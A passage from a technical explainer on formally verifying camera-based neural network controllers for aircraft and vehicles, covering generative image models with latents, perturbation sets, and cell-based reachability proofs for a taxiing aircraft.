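2. Fit a line below the samples. Between them, the true curve may still dip under the line.
3. Use a Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change, to bound the worst dip. Split the interval further wherever this bound is too loose.
4. Lower the line by that amount, so that it lies below the whole curve.

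Suppose two samples are a tenth of a degree apart, the line is 0.02 below the curve at the first and 0.01 below it at the second, and the gap can change by at most 0.5 per degree. The curve can then dip at most 0.01 below the line between the samples, so lowering the line by 0.01 keeps it from rising above the curve there.

The earlier method could not handle perspective, so Durand and colleagues compared the two methods on flat rotations. For small colour photographs rotated by up to 5°, the time per image fell by 89%, from 910 to 99 seconds. For rotations of up to 20°, it fell by 40%, and the bounds were up to 7% tighter.

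Few networks passed when the camera moved. For handwritten digits, Durand and colleagues verified 76% of images when the camera turned by up to 1°, 25% at 5° and none at 10°. They verified no traffic-sign images under any camera movement they tried. For a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible in images from an approaching aircraft's camera, they verified only 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

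The runway classifier was not trained to be robust. A failed proof doesn't mean that a real change of view would fool it, because the lines also allow images that no camera position produces. The formula for a moving camera assumes that the scene is flat and that nothing comes into view from behind an obstacle. It cannot supply what was outside the original photograph, so the program has to fill in the edges. For turns of up to 2.5°, 34% of the small photographs passed with black edges and 42% with edges that mirrored the image.

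When the camera moves 1 m to the right, the taxiing network's position reading should change by 1 m, whereas a classifier's correct answer stays the same after a small camera movement. Verifying a steering network therefore requires a formula that links each image to the vehicle's state.

### Drawing the runway from the aircraft's position

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, wrote such a formula for a landing aircraft. The runway is two parallel lines 40 m apart and 3,000 m long, and nothing else is visible. The camera is an ideal pinhole with 16 × 16 pixels, and a pixel is 1 if a line passes through it and 0 otherwise.

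Santa Cruz and Shoukry turned this camera into a neural network with weights set by hand. For each pixel, the network checks whether the runway line crosses any of the pixel's four edges, which takes 68 ReLUs per line. Perspective involves dividing by distance, which ReLUs can't do exactly, so they describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image, which moves the division outside the network. Joining the camera network to the controller gives a single network that maps state to command.

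The proof divides the states into 4,096 small cubes. For each cube, a separate analysis of the aircraft's motion finds how far the command can differ from the one at the cube's centre without leading to an unsafe state within 20 steps, or two seconds. A verifier then checks that the joined network stays within that margin throughout that cube.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller passed. Checking a cube took 76 seconds on average, so checking all 4,096 at that rate would take about 86 hours. The aircraft flew at constant speed and always pointed towards the runway, so the controller only changed its pitch. The method can also fail to prove that a safe controller is safe.

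In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use the fact that a camera with finite resolution takes exactly the same image from every point in a small region. The network must give the same command throughout that region, so it needs to be run only once per region. Their tool, AirVerif, divides the starting region into such pieces, moves each piece according to its command, and checks whether it hits anything on the way. It then divides the moved pieces and repeats the process until they have all reached the target.

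Habeeb and colleagues tested a drone that follows a road past tree-like obstacles. Its network takes 49 × 49 images and outputs left, straight on or right. The tool requires the position and colour of every surface in the scene, which they built from up to 286 coloured triangles. The camera always faces the same way, even when the drone turns.

A version of the tool that merges pieces with the same command settled all 18 cases. It proved 11 safe and found collisions in the other seven, typically over a flight of about 9.5 m. In most cases the drone started somewhere in a 1 cm cube, which is a millionth of a cubic metre. For the most complex scene, the proof covered only a quarter of a cubic centimetre.

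Habeeb and colleagues also compared a search based on these regions with ordinary simulation from random starting points. In the seven cases with collisions, the region search found at least one collision in each, the first within 12 minutes, while half an hour of simulation found none.

Both proofs depend on a noiseless camera. Random sensor noise would make two images taken from the same point differ, so AirVerif's regions of identical images would no longer exist. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the lack of image noise as a limitation.

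### Changes without a short formula

Some weather still fits a formula. Fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so a and b would have to vary from pixel to pixel, but on a flat runway the camera's geometry gives the distance for each pixel.

Rain on a lens consists of many drops, each with its own position, size and shape. Worn paint has a ragged outline that differs from one dash to the next. A reflection in a puddle depends on the sky, the edge of the water and the camera's position. An engineer could describe a tyre mark as a straight dark strip with a position, width and darkness, but the proof would then cover only such strips, not the curved, fading marks that tyres leave.

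Even where formulas exist, a proof for dim light and another for a tilted camera do not cover a dim image from a tilted camera. That requires a joint formula that a verifier can handle. The lighting formulas also start from a photograph, so each proof applies to only one view of the runway. The geometric models can render a view for every state, but only of simple scenes, such as two white lines or a few hundred triangles. To get realistic images for every state, researchers have trained neural networks on examples to generate them.

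## How does a generative model turn visual conditions into a few parameters?

A generative model that replaces the camera takes the vehicle's state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, and produces an image. Changing the latents changes the image even when the state stays the same. A small box of inputs, with a range for each state variable and each latent, then represents every image the camera could deliver from near a given position. The model learns from example images, so nobody has to write formulas for asphalt or sunlight. But the box represents a range of weather only if the examples included that weather and the model learned to reproduce it through the latents.

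### Ten thousand views of a runway

Katz and colleagues built such a model for the taxiing aircraft. They placed the simulated aircraft in 10,000 random states, up to 11 m from the centreline and up to 30° off course, on a 200 m stretch that begins about 300 m down the runway. They shrank each frame to the 8 × 16 values the controller takes as input and labelled it with the aircraft's position and heading. On average, only seven or eight of these images fall within each 1 m range of distance from the centreline and 1° range of heading.

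The model is a conditional GAN (cGAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator G takes a state Y and a pair of latents Z, each a random number between −1 and 1, and draws an image. The discriminator D takes an image together with a state and estimates the probability that the image is real. Training makes each network's loss as low as possible. The generator's loss is

average of log(1 − D(G(Z, Y), Y))

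and the discriminator's loss is

average of log(1 − D(X, Y)) + average of log D(G(Z, Y), Y)

where X is a real image. Suppose the discriminator gives a generated image a 20% chance of being real. The generator's loss for that image is log 0.8, or −0.22. If a better image raises the estimate to 70%, the generator's loss falls to −1.20, while the discriminator's term for the image rises from −1.61 to −0.36. The discriminator also receives the state, so it can learn to reject a realistic view that belongs to a different position.

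Neither loss specifies what the latents represent. Using them helps the generator because real images from nearly the same state differ, and without them it would produce only one image per state. On this stretch of runway, the view changes mainly as the painted dashes pass by. The generator does not receive the aircraft's position along the runway, so it can represent these differences only through its two latents.

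### A copy that a verifier can handle

This generator is a convolutional network, a common design for images. Most verification tools need a simpler network of fully connected layers and ReLUs, so Katz and colleagues trained a second generator, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy the first. Its loss is

average of ‖G₁(z, s) − G₂(z, s)‖₁ − 0.007 · D(G₂(z, s), s)

where G₁ is the original, G₂ the copy, s the state and z the latents. The first term adds up the differences between the two images, pixel by pixel. The second gives a small reward for images that the discriminator takes for real. The copy has about 232,000 parameters, a twelfth as many as the original.

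Katz and colleagues also trained the same small network directly against the discriminator, without an original to copy. This version produced only views from between the dashes, a failure called mode collapse. It can happen because a generator can lower its loss by producing a few kinds of image well, and nothing in the loss forces it to produce the rest. A proof based on this version would have left out every view with a dash close ahead. Leaving out the views between dashes instead might have been worse, because the noise search found the controller easiest to disturb there.

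The copy outputs 128 values, the same number the controller takes as input, so Katz and colleagues joined the two into one network with four inputs: position, heading and the two latents. A verifier can divide position and heading into 128 steps each and check the resulting 16,384 cells. Dividing up the pixel values instead would give 2¹²⁸ cells, even if each pixel's range were only split in half.

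In their initial verification results, Katz and colleagues found that the generator often produced images with artefacts when a latent was near the end of its range. They therefore cut both ranges from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the square of possible latent values. The cut excludes images that no camera would take, but it could also exclude some realistic ones. They checked how closely the generator could still match the training images and found no significant loss.

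They meant the latents to capture differences along the runway, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They give lighting and skid marks as examples of what noise bounds miss, and so as a reason to use a generative model, but they report no experiment that varies either. They left other weather and times of day to future work. A proof over the full range of these latents therefore covers dashes and gaps on one stretch of runway, but not sunset or rain.

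Later descriptions can make the coverage sound wider than it is. The 2026 verification competition reused the joined network, and Ladner and colleagues describe its latents as accounting for "environmental changes".

The competition also included a generator for the braking car, which takes four latents and the distance to the obstacle as inputs. The task was to check the generator itself. The discriminator has a second output that estimates the distance shown in the picture, and the verifier must prove that this estimate stays close to the input distance for a small range of latents. This matters because a generator that draws the obstacle at the wrong distance would undermine any braking proof built on it. However, the check relies on the discriminator to measure the distance correctly.

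### The case against latents

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li et al., 2025) argues that latents are harmful in verification. If a latent has no physical meaning, an engineer has no basis for choosing a tight range, so the range must be wide and the verifier has to cover many images that the camera never produces. The paper's world model has no latents and generates exactly one 96 × 96 image for each state.

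They train it on camera images with known states, using the loss

average over pixels of w(Î − I)² + λ(C(Î) − C(I))²

where I is the real image, Î the drawn one and C the controller. To set the weight w of each pixel, they slide a blank patch over the image and measure how much the controller's action changes. Pixels that affect the action get a higher weight, so the model spends little effort on the background. The second term penalises drawn images that lead to a different action from the real ones. Geng and colleagues set λ to 0.1. At 100, the images become much less accurate while the actions barely improve, and the model fits the controller rather than the camera.

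This model was compared with a cGAN that has two latents on four simulated systems. For each small box of starting states, a verifier computed an interval for the safety margin, which is the amount by which a run meets or misses its requirement. An interval entirely above zero proves that every run from the box meets the requirement, but one that spans zero is inconclusive. The table shows the average width of these intervals.

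| System | cGAN with latents | World model without latents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a moving cart | 0.963 | 0.014 | 69 |
| Car climbing a hill | 0.322 | 0.173 | 1.9 |
| Pendulum | 1.533 | 0.793 | 1.9 |
| Braking car | 1.832 | 0.477 | 3.8 |

The cGAN's intervals were thus 1.9 to 69 times as wide, though the ratio was below 4 in three of the four systems. Besides having different latents, the cGAN learned by competing with a discriminator, while the world model learned by matching images directly. Geng and colleagues tested a version of their model without the controller term, and its intervals were still much narrower than the cGAN's on the cart and the braking car. But they did not test a version trained the same way with latents added, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the latents.

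The comparison also assumes that latents have nothing to represent. Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function of the state alone, so each state has only one correct image and any variation that a latent adds is an error. On a real runway, the same state produces different images at noon and at dusk, and a model would need some of the extra width to cover them.

A model without latents can't reproduce such differences even if the training images contain them. Suppose that, at some state, a pixel shows paint with a value of 0.9 in half of the images and asphalt with a value of 0.4 in the other half. A model trained to minimize squared error would output 0.65, which looks like faded paint and appears in none of the images. A proof based on this model would cover neither the paint nor the asphalt. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may struggle with large variations in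 lighting.

### Latents with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues made this objection in September 2026, writing that a deterministic world model is easier to verify but has no variation to bound. They also agreed with part of the case against cGANs. The braking generator's four latents each range from −0.01 to 0.01, and nobody can say which weather or lighting that range represents.

They solve this by using measurable quantities as latents. In their colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0° at the horizon to 90° overhead. A proof over the full range then covers a condition an engineer can name, to the extent that the model renders it correctly.

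The model first turns the state s into a coarse grid of numbers and then enlarges it in three stages:

h₀ = reshape(W₀s + b₀)

hₖ = ReLU(BN(ConvT(hₖ₋₁))), for k = 1, 2, 3

ConvT is a transposed convolution, a layer that here doubles the width and height of the grid, and BN is batch normalisation, which after training only multiplies and shifts each channel by fixed amounts. The final grid, h₃, consists of eight channels of 32 × 32 numbers. The latents z have had no effect so far. They come in through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which scales and shifts each channel:

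FiLM(h; z) = (1 + γ(z)) ⊙ h + β(z)

Here ⊙ means that one factor multiplies every number in a channel. Both γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant, which the model learns. It applies FiLM twice, once to h₃ and once to the image that a last convolution makes from it:

g(s, z) = tanh(FiLM(Conv(FiLM(h₃; z)); z))

The tanh at the end keeps every pixel within a fixed range.

FiLM has the same form as the brightness and contrast formula ax + b, but it acts on learned patterns as well as on the finished image. Suppose one channel responds to the outline of the obstacle, with a value of 0.8 along its edges. If 1 + γ is 0.4 when the sun is on the horizon and 1 when it is overhead, the edge values are 0.32 and 0.8 respectively. The edges stay in the same place because the whole channel is multiplied by the same factor. Akinwande and colleagues chose this design so that the state would control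 the scene's geometry and the latents would control its appearance.

The design also limits how the image can change with the sun's altitude. For a fixed state, each pixel's value before the tanh is at most a quadratic function of that altitude, because the two FiLM steps multiply two linear functions. As the sun climbs, a pixel can therefore brighten steadily or darken once and recover, but it can't darken twice, as it would if two separate shadows crossed it.

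The product of γ(z) and h is harder to verify than the other layers because both factors vary. Akinwande and colleagues enclose it between linear functions, using a standard method called the McCormick relaxation. If the factor a is at least a₁ and the value h is at least h₁, then (a − a₁)(h − h₁) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

ah ≥ a₁h + h₁a − a₁h₁

The other combinations of limits give three similar inequalities. When a is between 0.4 and 1 and h is between 0.5 and 0.8, the true product at the midpoint is 0.455, and the inequalities place it between 0.41 and 0.50. Narrower ranges give tighter bounds, so a verifier can improve the result by splitting the range of sun altitudes.

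### Training on the sun's altitude

To train the model, Akinwande and colleagues recorded 240 simulated approaches to an obstacle in CARLA, totaling 13,056 frames. They drew the sun's altitude at random for each approach and kept it fixed throughout. The braking controller acted on the true state, and the simulator supplied the state and the sun's altitude for every frame. They used 150 approaches for training, 40 for validation and 50 for testing, so no test image came from an approach used in training.

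The loss adds the average absolute difference between the generated and real pixels to a term that penalises structural differences. Unlike the loss of Geng and colleagues, it does not involve the controller, so the same model can be used with several controllers. The model has 28,591 parameters and takes about 30 seconds to train on one H100 GPU.

In a proof with this model, the sun's altitude can take a new value at every step, twenty times a second. The real sun can't move this way, just as the puddle can't jump from side to side, but the proof must still cover such changes, which may leave some cells unresolved.

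The model still averages over anything that varies in the images but isn't among its latents. If clouds had changed the light in the training runs, images with the same state and sun altitude would have differed, and the model would have generated a blend of them. Adding a latent for cloud cover would solve this, but every training image would need a record of its cloud cover. A simulator can provide such records automatically. For a real camera, the sun's altitude can be calculated from the time and location, but someone would have to measure the position and darkness of every skid mark.

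So far, Akinwande and colleagues have described one physical latent in one simulated system. They also trained world models on the runway images from Katz and colleagues, but without a physical latent, so their work does not show how the taxiing controller performs in changing light.

The two groups disagree less than the dispute suggests, since both want each latent to represent something specific. Geng and colleagues already include two constants in the state of their braking car, the strength of its brakes and its deceleration without braking. The sun's altitude could be another such constant if their image model took it as an input. Neither group has compared the two designs on the same system, so it is not known how much a physical latent widens the intervals.

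### Learned changes to a single photograph

Other researchers keep the photograph and train a model to alter it. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images that show the same thing before and after a change, such as one room under two lamps. They train a generator g that takes the original photograph x and a latent vector z and draws the altered version. The set of permitted changes is then

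S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

This resembles a noise bound, except that the limit ε applies to the latents and not to the pixels.

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). During training, an encoder compresses each pair of original and altered images into a latent vector, and the generator rebuilds the altered image from that vector and the original. The loss also penalises vectors that deviate from a normal distribution predicted by another network from the original alone. This keeps the vectors for real changes close together, so a ball of moderate size can contain them.

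Wong and Kolter prove that if training succeeds to a stated degree, the set contains a close approximation of the altered image. The proof gives the radius and the size of the remaining error. They acknowledge that, in practice, autoencoders may not reach the accuracy at which this error vanishes. The theorem also allows the set to contain unrealistic images. Missing images are a more serious problem for a safety proof, because unrealistic ones can only make the proof harder.

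A generative model learned a set of lighting changes from about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings. Networks were then trained to label the materials in a picture, such as wood or fabric. The table shows their accuracy under ordinary lighting changes and under the worst change a search could find within the largest radius.

| Training | Ordinary lighting changes | Worst lighting found |
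|---|---|---|
| One lighting angle | 37.2% | 14.9% |
| All the photographed lightings | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Worst-case lighting from the generator | 41.7% | 35.4% |

Training on the worst generated lighting helped against the worst case but reduced accuracy somewhat under ordinary changes. These figures come from a search, so worse lighting may exist within the radius.

Wong and Kolter also certified networks by randomised smoothing, which runs a network on many randomly altered inputs and combines the outputs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* notes that smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than the deterministic one a verifier gives.

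Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, obtained deterministic proofs by joining a CVAE's generator to an image classifier, much as Katz and colleagues had joined theirs to the controller. The main obstacle was the generator's last layer. Image generators often end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixels between 0 and 1, while many verifiers are built for the straight pieces of a ReLU. Their procedure works as follows:

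1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and try to prove the property.
2. If the proof succeeds, it also holds for the real network, because the lines form an over-approximation.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, run it through the real network to see whether it is genuine.
4. If it is not, tighten the lines around that point only and try again.

The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified small photographs could be certified within 20 minutes each. δ is the largest permitted size of the latent vector.

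| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

An uncertified photograph may still be safe, since the verifier may have run out of time. The rows are also hard to compare because each change has its own generator, and δ = 0.5 may mean thick fog in one and a slight change in brightness in another.

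The ranges are narrow compared with the distribution that the CVAE learned. The latents are measured in standard deviations of that distribution. With a single latent, 38% of the distribution lies within 0.5 standard deviations of the mean and only 8% within 0.1, and these shares shrink with more latents. Even the widest fog test therefore leaves out most of the fog the generator can produce.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues suggest that people inspect the generated images and counterexamples. When a proof fails, this inspection may reveal a weakness in the classifier or show that the generator needs more training. They also note that collecting paired images can be expensive, because someone has to photograph the same street in different conditions.

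### A line through latent space

A visual change can also be represented as a path between two images. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image as two latent vectors. As a point moves along the straight line between them, the generator produces images of a head turning from one side to the other. They wanted to prove that a second network, which detects 40 attributes such as baldness, gives the same answers for every image along the line.

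Verifiers that use convex shapes failed because, as with rotated images, the shapes also had to include averages of the images, in this case a blurred double face that the generator never produces. Mirman and colleagues instead follow the line itself, which the ReLU layers turn into a chain of straight segments. The number of segments can become very large, so their tool, ApproxLine, replaces some short neighbouring segments with boxes to save memory.

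ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same throughout the turn. In another test, it followed a line that added a moustache to a face and proved that 30 attributes did not change. The answer for "no beard" changed, and ApproxLine showed that it was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

Such precise figures are possible because a line has only one parameter. The same method could follow a line from a dry runway to a wet one, but it would not cover a wet, dark runway unless someone chose another line. Images along the line may also combine several changes. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) therefore requires each direction in latent space to correspond to one kind of change, and the image to change continuously along it. It notes that generative models hardly ever meet both requirements without further work.

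Like the lighting formulas, these methods start from an existing image, so none of them can replace the camera in a closed loop by itself.

### Large generators for testing

The most realistic image generators are too large for current verifiers, but engineers can still use them to search for failures. An early example is *DeepRoad* (2018), which trained a GAN on pictures of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube videos. It added this weather to real driving scenes and compared three steering networks' outputs before and after. A driver would normally steer about the same way in both scenes, so a large change in steering suggests an error. The tests found thousands of these inconsistencies. Because they used individual images, they do not show how many would have taken a car off the road.

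*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses diffusion models in closed-loop tests to redraw a driving simulator's frames with different weather, seasons or surroundings. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears, usually guided by a text description. The simulator still calculates how the car moves, so only the view changes.

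Three ways of redrawing a frame were tried. Instruction editing changes the whole picture according to a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting leaves the road untouched and replaces everything around it. Inpainting with refinement starts the same way, then reworks the whole picture so that the road and its surroundings match.

A generative model may redraw the road with a wrong bend or an extra junction, and a car that follows it would fail the test even if its controller worked correctly. Baresi and colleagues therefore used another network to mark the road in the original and generated images, and discarded generated images in which the two outlines differed too much. The share of valid images ranged from 52% to 99% depending on the method, and was highest for inpainting.

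Diffusion models take seconds to generate each image, and the surroundings may differ greatly between successive frames. Baresi and colleagues solved both problems by training a smaller, faster network on the diffusion model's images. Katz and colleagues had also replaced their generator with a copy, but they did so to make verification easier.

Four lane-keeping systems failed a total of 600 times in 108 simulations, 20 times as many failures as under the simulator's own conditions. The simulations took only 2% longer. In CARLA, the method also found 25 red-light violations and three collisions by a more advanced driving system that earlier tests had missed.

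These tests are less informative about the road surface. Inpainting achieves its high validity by copying the road unchanged, so it can't add puddles, skid marks or worn paint. Methods that redraw the road can add them, but they produce more invalid images. The check may also discard images in which snow or glare hides the edge of the road, even though engineers would want to test those conditions. The simulator also doesn't make snowy roads slippery.

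Some driving generators, such as DriveGAN, also predict how the car moves. Baresi and colleagues consider these less suitable for testing, because the learned physics may be wrong and the training data may contain no collisions. Some evidence from robotics supports learned simulators. Akinwande and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues (2026) on two-armed robots as showing that failures found in a world model can carry over to the real system.

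### What each type of model has covered

Of the models a verifier can handle, only the one that includes the sun's altitude links a physical measure of lighting to the vehicle's state. For weather, the proofs cover mild fog in small photographs, and closed-loop results come only from tests. None of these models has a parameter for skid marks.

| Type of model | What varies | Physical meaning | Verifiability | Lighting, weather or skid marks |
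|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN for taxiing | View along 200 m of runway | None assigned to the latents | Yes, after copying into a small ReLU network | None |
| World model without latents | Nothing at a fixed state | No latents | Yes, with narrower intervals than a cGAN | None |
| World model with a physical latent | Sun altitude, 0° to 90° | Yes, in degrees | Yes, for most of the simulated braking states | Lighting |
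| Learned changes to one photograph | Lighting, fog, blur and others | The kind of change is known, but its strength has no physical unit | Yes, for small classifiers and one image at a time | Lighting and fog |
| Line through latent space | One path between two images | Depends on the images at the two ends | Yes, along that path | None; shown for faces |
| Large generators for testing | Weather, season and surroundings | A text description or example images | No, only testing | Lighting and weather |

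## How is a controller verified through a generative model?

Joining the generator to the controller turns the image into an intermediate result inside one larger network:

φ = C(g(p, θ, z₁, z₂))

Here g is the generator, C is the controller, p and θ are the aircraft's position and heading, z₁ and z₂ are the latents, and φ is the steering angle. The four inputs p, θ, z₁ and z₂ replace the controller's 128 pixel inputs. The pixels still vary, but only in combinations that the generator can produce.

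As in the noise search, the steering law is merged into the last layer, so the verifier bounds the steering angle directly. This gives a tighter result than bounding the two readings separately. Suppose the position reading is 3 m too high whenever the heading reading is 5° too low. The two errors nearly cancel, changing the steering angle by only −0.74 × 3 + 0.44 × 5 = −0.02°. A verifier that bounded each reading separately would have to allow for changes of up to 4.4° in either direction.

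Katz, Corso and colleagues used the joined network in 2021 to prove where the taxiing aircraft can go. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the states, from −11 to 11 m and from −30° to 30°, into 128 × 128 cells. Each of the 16,384 cells is 17 cm wide and covers 0.47° of heading.
2. For each cell, find a lower and an upper bound on the steering angle over all its states and all latents.
3. Compute a box that contains every state the aircraft can reach from the cell by the time the next image arrives.
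4. List every cell that this box touches.

The result is a table of successors, N(c), which lists the cells the aircraft might occupy one second after being in cell c. Building this table takes almost all the computing. Proving that the aircraft stays on the runway then only requires looking up entries.

The method comes from work on aircraft collision avoidance. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applied it to networks whose inputs are a few numbers, such as the altitude difference between two aircraft. A generator and a camera-based controller together form a network that also takes a few numbers as input.

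### Bounding the steering angle

The second step uses DeepZ, a verification method that Singh, Gehr and colleagues developed for image classifiers in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. DeepZ represents each quantity in the network as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, which each lie between −1 and 1. Suppose one unit has the value 2 + e and another has the value 1 + e, where e describes the aircraft's position within the cell. Taken separately, the units range from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 2, so their difference could be anything from −1 to 3. But both expressions contain the same e, which cancels when DeepZ subtracts them, so DeepZ computes a difference of exactly 1. The set of values that such expressions describe is called a zonotope.

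Zonotopes pass through a layer's weights exactly, but a ReLU bends them when its input x can be either negative or positive. If x ranges from l to u, DeepZ replaces the ReLU's output with

y = λx + μ + μe′, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

and e′ is a new unknown between −1 and 1. For x between −1 and 3, λ is 0.75 and μ is 0.375, so y lies between 0.75x and 0.75x + 0.75. This strip contains the correct output for every x. It also contains impossible outputs, such as −0.75 when x is −1, where a real ReLU gives 0. Singh and colleagues prove that no other strip of this kind has a smaller area, but the joined network has about a thousand ReLUs, and the slack accumulates.

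Branch and bound removes much of this slack. Suppose DeepZ proves that the steering angle in some cell never exceeds −2.2°, while the highest angle found by running the network on sample inputs is −3.1°. The true maximum lies between the two. The algorithm cuts the box of inputs in half, for example by splitting the range of one latent, and bounds each half. If the new bounds are −2.9° and −2.6°, the bound for the whole cell falls to −2.6°, and the algorithm next splits the half that produced it. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds because fewer ReLUs can switch between zero and positive values. The algorithm can stop at any point and still have a valid bound.

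These splits are temporary. The final bounds apply to every state in the cell and to the full range of both latents.

### One cell followed for one second

The aircraft in the introduction was 2 m from the centreline and pointing 5° away from it. That state lies in the cell spanning 1.89 to 2.06 m and 4.69° to 5.16°. With perfect readings, the steering angle in this cell would be between −3.8° and −3.5°. Suppose the latents cause reading errors that widen this range to between −4.5° and −3.0°.

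The steering angle φ stays fixed for the 20 steps until the next image, and the heading changes by 57.3 × tan φ degrees in that second. The method can find the limits from the extreme values alone, because a larger heading always leads to a larger position and a larger steering angle always leads to a larger heading. The highest heading combines the cell's highest heading with the weakest turn back, giving 5.16° − 3.00° = 2.15° after rounding. The lowest combines the cell's lowest heading with the strongest turn back, giving 4.69° − 4.51° = 0.18°. The same combinations give the limits on position.

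| | Position | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cell | 1.89 to 2.06 m | 4.69° to 5.16° |
| Box after one second | 2.11 to 2.39 m | 0.18° to 2.15° |
| Cells that the box touches | 2.06 to 2.41 m | 0° to 2.34° |

The box touches two columns and five rows of cells, so this cell has ten successors. With perfect readings, the aircraft in the introduction reached 2.28 m and 1.3°, which is inside the box.

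The result overestimates the possibilities in two ways. First, the lower limit on heading combines the smallest heading error with the strongest turn, although a controller that reads the images well turns hardest when the error is largest. Second, the table includes every cell the box touches in full, even if the box covers only part of it. In an example by Cai and colleagues on the same grid, a single cell led to 18 cells after one second and 55 after two.

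A complete proof also has to check the box after each of the 20 steps. Even with perfect readings, an aircraft near the edge can go about 10 cm past the 10 m mark and return before the next image, so a check made once a second would miss this.

### Cells that might reach the edge

The first recursion finds every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway. Let U(c) be 1 for such a cell and 0 for the others. Every cell that includes positions beyond 10 m starts with U(c) = 1, which is 1,536 cells on this grid. For the rest,

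U(c) = the largest value of U(c′) among the successors c′ in N(c)

A program starts these other cells at 0 and applies the rule until nothing changes. It also has to give a 1 to any cell from which the aircraft might turn more than 30° off course, because the table has no entries beyond that angle.

Suppose four cells, A, B, C and D, lie in a line towards the edge. An aircraft in A stays in A, and one in B can stay there or go to A. An aircraft in C can go to B or D, and one in D can go to C or over the edge. In the first round D gets a 1, and in the second round C gets a 1 because it might lead to D. A and B keep their zeros because neither leads to C or D.

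An aircraft in A or B is safe for all time. Each step can only add possibilities. The steering bounds include every command the joined network can output, the box includes every resulting state, and the table includes every cell the box touches. Any path the aircraft can take therefore appears in the table as a chain of cells, and no chain from A or B reaches the edge.

The 1 for cell C is much weaker evidence. Perhaps every aircraft that goes from C to D arrives in the left half of D, while only those in the right half go over the edge. The chain from C to the edge would then join pieces of different paths, and no single aircraft could follow it. On the taxiing grid, such jumps from one part of a cell to another can add as much as 17 cm of imaginary drift every second.

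Cai and colleagues found a false alarm of this kind when they made the cells twice as wide and twice as high. With the method described here, an aircraft starting within 9 m of the centreline and 10° of its direction seemed able to leave the runway after three seconds. A more precise analysis on the same coarse grid proved that it couldn't.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general form of this recursion, for vehicles whose motion is partly random. Each cell gets an upper bound on its probability of failure. The bound averages over the random outcomes but assumes the most dangerous action that the network might choose anywhere in the cell. The taxiing equations contain no randomness, and the proof assigns no probabilities to the latents, so each cell's bound is either 0 or 1. It is 1 even if the aircraft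 would leave the runway only under an extremely rare sequence of views.

### Where the aircraft can go over time

The second recursion uses the same table to follow a whole set of starting states forward. R₀ contains every cell that overlaps the starting set, and

Rₜ₊₁ = all successors of all cells in Rₜ

If no cell in R₀ through Rₜ includes positions beyond the edge, the aircraft is safe for t seconds. If Rₜ₊₁ also equals Rₜ, every later set is the same, and the proof holds for all later times. Julian and Kochenderfer note that the sets may never settle, in which case the program should check whether they repeat in a cycle.

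The collision-avoidance system also showed a limit of the method. When the pilot's acceleration could vary more, the sets eventually included a near-collision. The analysis could not establish whether the aircraft could really come that close or whether the over-approximation had caused the result.

### The guarantees for the taxiing aircraft

Using the first recursion, Katz, Corso and colleagues found a region of states from which the aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway for every sequence of latents. In the inconclusive states, the aircraft is near the runway's edge and pointing outwards.

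Some of these states are dangerous whatever image the network receives. An aircraft 9 m from the centreline and pointing 20° outwards is 10.08 m from it one second later, even with perfect readings. Other states may be inconclusive only because the bounds are loose. The recursion assigns 1 to both kinds, so a separate simulation is needed to distinguish them.

For the second recursion, the aircraft started anywhere within 10 m of the centreline, heading within 10° of its direction. The set of reachable states shrank towards the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds. When Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same method, the set stopped changing after 22 seconds. By then it had shrunk from the 5,192 cells that overlapped the starting set to 661, or 4% of the grid.

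Despite this result, the aircraft can still leave the runway from some of those starts. An aircraft that is 10 m out and pointing 10° outwards goes about 0.4 m past the edge before it turns back, again with perfect readings. The second recursion shows that the aircraft ends up near the centreline, and the first identifies the states from which it gets there without crossing the edge.

The proof holds "for all later times" in the surrogate system, where the runway never ends, but it does not cover an intersection beyond the 200 m of runway in the training images.

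The guarantee covers every starting state in the cleared region, including those that fall between a tester's samples. It also covers every image the generator can produce, but not adversarial noise.

The aircraft can therefore be provably safe near the centreline even though noise of 0.028 drives it off the runway from there. The two results also come from slightly different systems, because Julian and colleagues used a rudder law and X-Plane's model of how the aircraft moves.

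### Light that changes between images

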